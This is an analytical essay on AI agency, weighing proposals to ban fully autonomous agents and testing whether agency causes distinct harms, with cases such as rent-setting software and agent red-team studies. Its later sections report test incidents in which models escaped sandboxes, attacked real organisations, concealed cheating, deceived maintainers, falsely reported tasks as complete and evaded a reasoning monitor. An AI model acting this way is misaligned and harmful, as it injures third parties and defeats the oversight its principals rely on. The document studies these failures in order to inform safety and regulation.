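Whether an algorithmic system is an agent matters most directly for blame and moral status. Floridi and Sanders separated moral agency from responsibility, so it makes sense to blame the booking agent for overspending only if it is a moral agent in a stronger sense than theirs. Dung suggests that agency might also contribute to a being's moral status, that is, to whether people can wrong it. If the enactivists are right, the booking agent has nothing at stake in the trip, and the traveller does not wrong it by cancelling the request halfway through. If it has desires, cancelling might frustrate one of them, but showing that this matters would take a further argument, since the agent may feel nothing.

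## The argument for limiting how autonomous systems may become

A government can restrict AI agents without settling whether they are agents in a philosopher's sense. In 2023, Chan and colleagues suggested a threshold of agency above which the law could forbid a system's use in sensitive sectors. Other researchers would stop anyone from building the most autonomous systems. The fullest statement of that position is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). It argues that risks to people grow as users give up control to an agent, and that nobody should build agents that leave people with no control.

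### Five levels of control

Mitchell and colleagues define AI agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". Such software works out steps to suit its situation, in surroundings where the same action may not always have the same result. They distinguish five levels by who controls which steps the program runs, in what order and for how long. In the table's examples, a customer writes to an online shop about a broken lamp.

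| Level | What the model does | What people still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect the program's flow | Everything | It summarises the complaint for an employee |
| Router | Chooses between paths | How each function works | It sends the complaint to refunds or to repairs |
| Tool call | Chooses a function's inputs and how to run it | What the functions do | It runs the refund function and fills in the amount |
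| Multi-step agent | Chooses each next step and when to stop | Which functions exist | It looks up the order, checks the stock and sends a new lamp |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing | It writes its own program to change the shop's order system |

Unlike Feng's levels of autonomy, which depend on the user's role, these levels depend on how the software works. A multi-step agent therefore stays at the same level whether it asks for approval at every step or never asks.

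Mitchell and colleagues prefer the word "autonomy" to "agency", because the standard philosophical view ties agency to mental states that nobody has shown AI systems to have. They therefore find no benefit of machine agency in philosophy to weigh against the risks. This adds little to their argument, since companies buy agents to get work done, not for the sake of agency.

### Fourteen values

To find out how risk changes with autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They picked out 14 values that people hope agents will serve or fear they will damage, and judged what happens to each as autonomy increases. An inherent risk comes from the underlying model and exists at every level. An amplified risk grows with autonomy. In a mixed effect, more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities.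 Some values show two of these patterns:

| Pattern | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified risk | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security | An agent with access to a bank account could empty it |
| Inherent and amplified risk | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness | One false statement by the model leads to a series of wrong actions |
| Mixed effect | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance | The agent finishes more tasks, but people spend longer untangling its mistakes |
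| Inherent risk and mixed effect | Equity, sustainability | Running the model causes carbon emissions, but the agent might find ways to reduce them |

Safety is the main concern behind the argument for limiting autonomy, partly because one failure can lead to others. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent and makes it send out confidential information can use that information to damage the user's finances or reputation and to find new victims.

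Nine of the 14 values therefore show risk increasing without an offsetting gain, but this count is weaker evidence than it seems. Accuracy, consistency and truthfulness overlap heavily, because language models' tendency to produce unreliable text harms all three. The rating for humanlikeness is also doubtful, since the paper itself describes both benefits and risks at every level. The analysis gives good reasons to expect more risk from more autonomy, but it does not measure the increase.

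### From rising risk to a ban

The fact that risk rises with autonomy is not enough to justify banning only the fifth and highest level. By the same reasoning, a multi-step agent is worse than a single tool call, and a tool call is worse than a router. To justify banning only the fifth level, Mitchell and colleagues need to show either that risk rises sharply there or that the level adds no further benefit.

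At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could bypass a safeguard or create a security breach its developers had not foreseen. This is a plausible reason to expect a jump in risk when agents can write their own code.

Their claim that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is harder to accept. By their own account, agents become more helpful at every level of autonomy, and very autonomous ones might solve environmental problems in ways that people would have missed. They note that supporters of artificial general intelligence hope it will help with climate change and hunger, and reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. This reply restates their position without showing that the same benefits would be available under human control.

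They also draw a lesson from 1980, when American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake. The incident is a strong reason to have a person check before anyone does something irreversible. But the computers were not writing their own code and would rank near the bottom of the five levels. The danger was that people might act on a false reading.

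### Code as the dividing line

Coding agents such as Claude Code routinely write a script, run it, read the error message and try again. In their table of levels, Mitchell and colleagues describe full autonomy as creating and executing new code, which would include Claude Code even when its user approves every command. Elsewhere they add the words "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that can work in only one folder. A ban based on the table would outlaw some of the most useful agents on the market, but adding the extra words would leave very few products affected, because nearly all have some constraints.

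The narrower definition is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues fear, but it matters only if the constraints hold. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 had constraints. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face, Mitchell's company, to find answers to their assignment in a safety exercise. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. A developer can therefore build an agent that the ban would permit, and the agent can still break its constraints. Mitchell and colleagues call for better ways to verify that agents cannot override the limits people set, and a ban would depend heavily on such methods.

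An agent's ability to write code is also an unreliable guide to how much harm it can do. An agent that can use only a bank's transfer function could empty an account without writing any code, while one that can write any code on an isolated machine can do little harm unless it gains access to other systems. For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy separately from autonomy.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a three-level model of autonomy from 1990. Systems at the first level achieve objectives that people set, those at the second also adapt to changes in their environment, and those at the third develop their own objectives. They argue against full autonomy, which they define as the third level without responsible human oversight. Claude Code would be allowed because a user gives it the task. However, they say that autonomous weapons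 at the second level would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversaw them. A rule that applied only to the third level would not address that danger.

### A system that explains but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are concerned with agency itself, especially in systems more capable than people. They argue that developers cannot reliably give an AI the right goal, and that almost any goal could lead a capable agent to adopt instrumental goals such as avoiding shutdown. The agent might hide its intentions until it could succeed. They do not claim to know how likely this is, but they invoke the precautionary principle because the harm could extend to human extinction.

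Their alternative is "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A doctor might ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, given the results of a trial. Even a forecast can affect the world, as when an election forecast influences voters. To prevent this, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on events.

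Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help researchers form hypotheses, design experiments, and work out how to build more intelligent systems safely. It could also be a guardrail for agents, estimating the probability of harm before each action. Software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people.

Such a limit would have to account for the number of actions. Suppose the guardrail allows anything with a risk of harm of up to 0.1 percent, and an agent takes 1,000 actions at exactly that limit. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one harm is

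1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The guardrail would have to be much stricter about each action in a long task, or assess the whole plan.

The proposal is mainly a research programme and does not call for banning all agents. Bengio and colleagues say that people should not build superintelligent agents unless they first find a way to make them safe by design. For other agents, they suggest reducing the danger by limiting their knowledge to one field, restricting what they can do, or limiting how far ahead they plan. Relying on Scientist AI alone would preserve much of AI's value to science, though a person would still have to run the experiments. It would give up most of the value of an agent that repairs software overnight.

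Scientist AI could also become an agent fairly easily, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. Software companies use much the same cycle to turn language models into agents. The design is meant to prevent accidents, so preventing misuse would still require security measures and laws. Bengio and colleagues also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power because its training objective has a single best solution, though a real system would only approximate that solution.

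### Prohibiting long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues propose an outright prohibition on long-term planning agents (LTPAs): "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs." A 2024 summary of the same title from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes LTPAs as advanced systems capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods. Cohen and colleagues would also have governments strictly control the resources needed to build one, and they discuss mandatory reporting.

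Their main reason is that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. A system that plans to maximise its reward has an incentive to remove humans from the loop, because they could withhold the reward. To find out whether it would do so, testers have to give it a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which a capable system might recognise. The OpenAI incident partly supports this argument, since a safety exercise ended in an attack on another company. But the exercise also exposed the agents' behaviour, so tests can still reveal a good deal about agents not skilled enough to hide what they do.

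If behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide, a regulator has to use other evidence, such as the computing power used in training, to decide what counts as "sufficiently capable". *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents on the basis of the action sequences they carry out autonomously. A regulator could examine these sequences in an agent's logs, but only after someone had built and run the agent.

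The proposals differ in what they would forbid and what people would lose:

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would allow | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run code beyond preset constraints | Agents with some human control | Solutions that need tools nobody thought to provide |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Systems that set their own objectives without responsible oversight | Systems that pursue people's objectives | Systems that choose useful projects unasked |
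| Bengio and colleagues | Superintelligent agents, until someone can make them safe by design | Scientist AI, and narrower or guarded agents | Handing whole jobs to the most capable systems |
| Cohen and colleagues | Sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | Weaker agents and short-term planners | Having AI run a business or research programme for years |

The prohibition on long-term planners could apply even to an agent that asked permission for every step, because a capable planner might work out how to win approval.

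A bill in the US Congress would also restrict planning ability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it is not law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would also forbid any system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the sponsors say current models can already automate AI research. The bill would therefore outlaw some existing systems because of what they can do, however closely people supervise them.

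### The case for delegating

People use agents to save themselves work, and close supervision can take away most of that benefit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If it handled 40 and she spent a minute checking each one, she would lose 40 minutes of every hour. If she only reviewed overall patterns once a month, she might learn too late that it had revealed a colleague's unpublished results.

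Baum and colleagues recommend doing more of the oversight in advance. The research leader would write down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must consult her, such as any message from a journalist. Afterwards she would inspect its logs and revise the rules. But a human secretary picks up many unstated expectations and can explain in conversation why something matters. An agent may do neither, so the leader has to put far more into words and will probably forget something.

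Mitchell and colleagues could accept this arrangement because a person still sets the limits. The example is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every action, but it does not show that anyone needs a fully autonomous system.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's exception allows full autonomy for reliable, contained systems with limited capabilities. A program that plays Go against itself is a simple example, since a person watching it would not make anyone safer. The exception is reasonable but narrow. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to stay in a test environment, but they clearly had the skills to leave it.

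A different kind of objection is that commercial pressure might keep a limit from lasting. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars. They think competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can stop it. Voluntary restraint has not looked very durable. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, yet by February 2026 NIST was listing shopping among the things agents do. This suggests that a limit would have to be binding, though it does not show that a limit would be wrong.

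### Whether a person in the loop keeps control

Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous agents, over which people retain some control. How much control they retain depends on what they do while the agent works and what they check afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Sixteen used agents several times a week or more, and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience. The researchers chose heavy users partly because they expected oversight to be even harder for other people.

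The developers exercised much of their control before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent in real time, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. Some noticed problems through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Stepping in did not always help, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

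Reviewing the finished code was the form of oversight they discussed most. It was hard because they had not written the code, there was a lot of it, and every correction by the agent could change something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
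- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language this person had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Developers also put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

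The study cannot show how often these developers lost control, because the researchers did not check the code for mistakes that reviewers had missed. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and most of the tasks were small. Longer tasks might require more monitoring, or make it harder. Still, the interviews give good reason to doubt that having a person present, even an expert, guarantees much control.

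A ban on fully autonomous agents would not solve this problem, because it also affects agents at the permitted levels of autonomy. In 1980, people caught the false alarm because they could compare separate warning systems. The developers in the study often judged an agent's work by the agent's own plan or summary. One developer, however, gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

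## Whether agency brings harms that earlier accounts miss

The case for limiting autonomy depends on a 2023 claim by Chan and colleagues that agency is "distinct from mistakes or bugs" and causes important harms of its own. If they were wrong, regulators could rely on earlier fairness research to deal with agents, and a legal threshold of agency would add little.

Before 2023, those researchers mostly described algorithmic harm in four ways, each with a usual remedy. Developers address bias by changing the data or the model, or a court stops the practice. If a system is opaque, someone discloses how it works. If it malfunctions, engineers repair it or its owner withdraws it. If it makes decisions about people automatically, the institution puts a person back in charge and lets people appeal. Agency explains something that these accounts miss only if the harm would remain after all four remedies.

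"Malfunction" needs a narrow definition here, such as failure at the task the operators set, because otherwise it could cover any behaviour that somebody dislikes. Michigan's fraud detector malfunctioned in this sense, but the recommenders that changed their users did not.

### Rent-setting software

Chan and colleagues gave rent-setting software as an example of systemic harm, but it is a hard case for their claim. The software came from RealPage, the largest American provider of programs for pricing rented flats. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's three pricing products used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts.

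In one of these products, a model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat, and two others predicted how likely a current tenant was to renew. The software combined these predictions with other information to recommend rents. It also had rules called guardrails, which the department said overrode the models in ways that tended to raise rents.

A made-up example shows why competitors' data is valuable. A landlord lets 100 flats at $2,000 a month and collects $200,000. If the landlord raises the rent to $2,100 and nearby buildings do not, eight tenants leave and the total falls to $193,200. If the nearby buildings raise their rents too, only two tenants leave and the total rises to $205,800. The increase brings in more money only if competitors also raise their rents, and the landlord normally has to guess whether they will. Software with access to competitors' renewal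 offers and expected vacancies removes much of the guesswork. In its lawsuit, the Justice Department quoted a RealPage executive who told a landlord that competitor data could reveal chances for a $50 increase instead of a $10 one.

The software had only modest agency. Landlords did not tell it how to arrive at a price, and it made forecasts, but it did not carry out a long series of actions towards a goal. Landlords could also reject its recommendations, although the department alleged that RealPage discouraged this through pricing advisers and an "auto accept" setting.

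None of the four older remedies would have helped much. The harm was not bias, since renters of every group could pay too much, and the software does not seem to have failed at the task landlords bought it for. Tenants could not see the shared data, but explaining the rent to them would not have lowered it. Putting a person in charge would have done little, because a landlord who approves each price by hand still charges a price based on competitors' confidential data.

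Rents could rise because competing landlords pooled their data and relied on a common model, and agency does not explain this harm any better. American antitrust law already had rules about competitors who share such information. In fairness research, the "social system harms" in Shelby's taxonomy are broad enough to include this case.

The government's settlement with RealPage fits this explanation, because it restricts the software's data much more than its autonomy. When the software produces a price, it may generally use only public information and the property owner's own confidential data. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases, and its existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state. But the software may accept recommended prices automatically, provided that each landlord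 sets the conditions individually.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). A group of states asked the court to let their own claims continue, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, and a court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

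According to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right. The settlements therefore do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

Agency would matter more if software fixed prices without people arranging it. Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a test of running a business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. A rule against pooling data might not stop such an agent, because it could propose the arrangement to a competitor.

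### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents with much more freedom than RealPage's software. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents, sometimes normally and sometimes trying to make them fail. Four of the agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a group chat and a memory that lasted between conversations. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own standing instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

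The paper presents eleven case studies and five more in which agents resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge an email. The table compares the main failures with how an older account would describe them.

| Failure | Older description | What the ability to act added |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions from people other than the owner | Weak access control | A stranger's request could change the owner's files |
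| Accepting an impostor as the owner | Weak identity checks | The impostor could use the agent's powers |
| Disclosing sensitive information | Breach of privacy | Access to email gave the agent more to disclose |
| Repeating actions in a loop | Malfunction | Very little, as a faulty script can do the same |
| Reporting unfinished tasks as complete | Malfunction | The owner might rely on something the agent had not done |
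| Passing unsafe practices to other agents | No close match | A fault could spread without a person passing it on |

The first two descriptions come from computer security. As with rents, a neighbouring field already had the right remedy, which is to verify who is giving an instruction and limit what the program can do. A harm can therefore be new to research on algorithmic fairness but already known in another field.

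Another failure is harder to describe as a security problem. During a dispute over confidential information, an agent had no way to delete emails because nobody had set up a tool for it, so it disabled its email program altogether. It did not properly check whether the information was gone. An ordinary program without a delete function would have returned an error and left everything else working. The failure to protect the information was a malfunction, but that does not explain why the agent damaged something else in the attempt. It could do so because it was free to choose its own method.

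Long-term planning played little part in the study. The software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needed attention, and it could also run scheduled tasks. Shapira and colleagues expected the agents to use these features to work through long projects, but the agents rarely did, and usually asked people for detailed instructions instead. Both features were faulty during much of the study, but even after repairs the agents took no more initiative unless someone explicitly told them to.

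Shapira and colleagues place the agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. Agents at that level can carry out a defined task, such as sending an email, but cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. If that rating is right, some of the damage came from wide permissions combined with poor judgement, and a more competent agent with the same permissions might have caused less.

The study shows that such failures are possible, which takes only one example. It does not show how common they are, because the researchers were trying to provoke failures and had placed no restrictions on the agents' tools.

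### Models that attacked real targets during tests

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI models had acted without authorisation against real people or companies during security tests. OpenAI (2026) published its statement on 21 July, and Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* (2026) in early August. In all the tests, the testers had instructed the models to break into something and had switched off filters that normally block such behaviour.

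| Tester | Assigned task | What the models did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Solve hacking exercises in an isolated environment | Left the environment and took test answers from another company's database | Hugging Face, and the holders of four accounts on other services |
| Anthropic | Retrieve hidden information from a fictional target | Entered real systems over an internet connection left open by mistake | Three organisations in the incidents disclosed in July |
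| AISI | Solve exercises on simulated networks | Tried to insert harmful code into public software and to deceive the people who maintain it | Software maintainers and other users of GitHub, with no known damage |

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21 percent), and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 percent).

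These rates are less informative than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the exercise's instructions also made it seem to have no permitted solution. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

A conventional fault explains much of what happened at Anthropic. The company told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. Closing the connection would have prevented the incidents, which Anthropic described in July as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model.

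That explanation works less well in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had not given its models direct internet access. The models found a flaw in other software that the software's maker did not know about, and they used it to get out. The flaw was an ordinary bug, but it had done no known harm in OpenAI's environment until the models searched for a way out. OpenAI says the models went to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow goal.

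Anthropic later changed its own interpretation. In August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and it then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which revealed no others of similar or worse severity. It also reran the models in the first three incidents from chosen points, changing the evidence in front of them. The three models responded differently:

- Mythos 5 had published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Clearer signs that the target was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
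- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, since it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.
- An unreleased research model had stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In most of the reruns, however, it continued.

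Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning reading evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. This bias does not involve social groups, so the fairness researchers' remedies would not reduce it.

Opacity did play a part. Anthropic's first interpretation relied on what the models had written about being in a simulation, and the company later said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from that. In a test, a new monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the target as simulated. Disclosing more of a model's explanations would not solve this problem if the explanations are unreliable.

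Fourie treats the disclosures as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals. The behavior they describe resembles what Chan and colleagues had worried about, systems that seek money or manipulate people without being told to. Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a phone number it needed, and in AISI's test it invented identities to pressure a maintainer. But when it could not find the money, it switched to a free service. Anthropic found no evidence in its incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task. The evidence supports the prediction that systems will take harmful intermediate steps, but it does not show them accumulating money or influence for later use.

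Greater skill made these incidents worse, the opposite of what one would expect from a malfunction in the narrow sense. A model too weak to leave OpenAI's environment could not have reached Hugging Face. Better training seems to help, though. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

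Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The disclosures therefore support the claim that agency can cause a distinct kind of harm much better than they support the claim that customers often suffer it.

### Old harms in new agents

Agents can also cause harms that fairness researchers would recognise immediately. The hiring agent imagined in the 2024 visibility paper works in four stages, from reading résumés to assessing the people it hired. Suppose that at each stage, women succeed at 94 percent of the rate for men. Every stage is comfortably above the 80 percent that American regulators use as a warning line. Over all four, however, women succeed at

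0.94⁴ ≈ 0.78

or 78 percent of the men's rate, which is below it.

The result would be the same if four separate programs or four human managers did the work. "Bias" describes the harm adequately, and an auditor could find the disparity by comparing final outcomes without knowing anything about the agent's plans. Planning might make it harder for the auditor to determine which stage to correct, especially if the agent changes its interview questions in response to earlier answers, but the harm is not new.

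Giving a language model tools does not remove the prejudices it learned from its training data. The security tests did not compare how models treat different groups of people, so they are not evidence that discrimination has become less important.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider view of what might go wrong by studying ordinary jobs. The researchers took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios describing the risks of using agents for them. The scenarios covered both automation, where an agent does the task alone, and augmentation, where it assists a worker. Forty-five workers judged 450 scenarios from their own lines of work and rated their plausibility at 4.03 out of 5 on average.

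La Malfa and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 15 categories of risk. The largest, at 30.6 percent, was erroneous actions, which include misunderstandings and incorrect recommendations. The second largest, at 21.3 percent, was capability erosion, in which workers gradually lose their skills or their ability to supervise the agent. Both arose mostly when an agent was assisting a worker. Operational failures and financial losses were more typical when an agent worked alone.

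These percentages do not measure what share of harm depends on agency, because the categories group scenarios by what goes wrong rather than by cause. A system with no more agency than COMPAS can make an incorrect recommendation, and people can lose a skill by relying on any dependable tool. The two largest categories mostly involve a worker who still does part of the job, so directness of impact is unlikely to be the main explanation for them.

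Other examples in the study do depend on how a system pursues its objective. A diagnostic agent rewarded for the number of cases it handles might put off the difficult ones. An agent checking products for defects might label every item defective to maximise its detection score, which would stop the factory. Both this kind of reward hacking and an ordinary mistake could count as erroneous actions, but reward hacking has to be fixed by changing the objective rather than by improving accuracy.

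The figures also describe expected harms more than observed ones. La Malfa and colleagues built their categories from 8,589 scenarios, of which less than 3 percent describe something that happened: 222 recorded workplace incidents and 11 failures from a live test of several agents. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, generated the rest, which may reflect the failings of agents at that time.

### Which characteristics explain the harm

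A characteristic explains a harm if changing it, and little else, would have prevented the harm or made it much less likely. Anthropic's reruns come close to testing this directly. For the other cases, the comparison has to be imagined.

| Case | Main explanation | Reason | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent-setting software | Shared data, not agency | Approving every price by hand would leave the harm in place | Restrict what data the software uses |
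| Hiring agent | Bias, not agency | Human managers with the same success rates would produce the same disparity | Compare outcomes between groups |
| Agents obeying strangers | Directness of impact | Without tools, an agent could only have replied | Check identities and narrow permissions |
| Agent disabling its email | Underspecification | It chose a drastic method that nobody had specified | Require approval for drastic steps |
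| Opus 4.7 attacking a real company | Underspecification | Signs that the attack was unauthorised made it much less common | State which targets are permitted |
| Mythos 5 publishing harmful software | Goal-directedness | It persisted despite fairly clear signs that the target was real | Change the training and block harmful actions |

The two Claude incidents need different remedies, although they look alike from outside. Opus 4.7 was not clearly told what it could attack, and clearer instructions would probably have prevented much of the harm. Such instructions might not have been enough for Mythos 5, which continued despite evidence that gave it good reason to stop. Mythos 5's task also fits the 2023 definition of goal-directedness unusually well, because the model either retrieved the hidden information or did not.

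Directness of impact contributed to every case in which an agent damaged something itself. A person who had to approve each action could have stopped Mythos 5, so the concept of automated decision-making describes this part of the problem correctly. But each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and having a person check every step would remove most of the benefit of delegating it. Automated blocking is more practical. In Anthropic's tests, its newest monitors, which can stop actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

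The role of long-term planning is uncertain. The long runs gave models time to try one approach after another, and OpenAI's models needed many connected steps to reach Hugging Face. But Anthropic's reruns varied the evidence a model saw, not how far ahead it could plan, so they cannot separate the effect of planning from that of persistence.

Chan and colleagues were therefore right that agency can cause harm that the four older accounts do not adequately explain. The strongest evidence comes from systems that found harmful ways to complete an assigned task. But the claim holds for fewer cases than their paper suggests, and it does not hold for their own example of rents.

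### What incident data would settle

No one can tell from the published incidents what share of harm agency causes. La Malfa and colleagues point out that incident databases contain only harms that someone observed, reported and made public, so gradual harms are easy to miss. Sudden harms can also go unnoticed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not detected the activity until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic missed one of its four incidents in its first review, which covered about 141,000 runs.

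A useful record of an incident would contain the agent's instructions, the tools it could use, every action it took, and which actions a person approved. It would also include the information available to the agent before each action, to show whether the agent lacked information or failed to use it. Investigators would then need to rerun the task with one thing changed, such as a permission or the wording of the goal. If they suspected discrimination, they would change the name or sex of the person affected.

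Companies would also have to report how many runs went well. Without that number, nobody can tell whether more agentic systems cause more harm or people just use them more often. Detecting rare harms also requires many runs. If an agent causes serious damage once in 10,000 tasks, a company would have to observe about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

The best comparison would give the same agent similar tasks under randomly assigned settings. Some runs would require approval for consequential actions, and researchers could also vary how precisely they specified the method and how long the agent could work before stopping. They would record any bias or ordinary fault. If harm increased with the agent's freedom even in runs with neither, agency would be a separate source of harm. Otherwise, better audits and repairs might be enough. Researchers would have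 to run the riskiest versions in a sealed environment, where a capable model might behave differently if it detected the test.

Slow harms require a different kind of study. To learn whether agents erode workers' skills, an employer could test two similar groups without assistance, give an agent to only one group, and test both again the same way a year later.

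## Whether calling a system an agent shifts blame away from people

Critics of agency language predict that people will blame a company less if they hear that its software acted by itself. Chan and colleagues doubt this. Several experiments are relevant to the question, and a Canadian tribunal and California's legislature have had to address the excuse that software acted by itself. Any discussion of the question needs to distinguish systems that actually have more freedom from those merely described as having it.

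### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

People normally expect the maker or operator of a machine to answer for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this stops being fair when the machine learns, because its maker and operator can no longer predict its behaviour. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his argument that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. In his view, society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which no one is responsible.

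Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the gap into four. There may be nobody who deserves blame (culpability), nobody who can explain to others why the harm happened (moral accountability), no official who can explain it to the public (public accountability), or nobody who feels obliged to prevent it (active responsibility). *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts John Danaher's argument that gaps are sometimes welcome because they relieve people of tragic choices. For example, a doctor might be glad to let software decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator.

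M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes nearly the reverse of shifting blame from people to a system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a customer who shouts at the employee beside the check-in kiosk when an airline cancels a flight.

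Suppose an agent sends 200 customers the wrong invoice after an employee has approved the whole batch with one click. The managers can blame the software for behaving unpredictably or the employee for not checking. Either way, nobody asks who decided that one person could approve 200 invoices at once. Rules that require human approval could therefore create crumple zones, especially if approvers rely on the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among software developers.

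### Reasons to doubt that there is a gap

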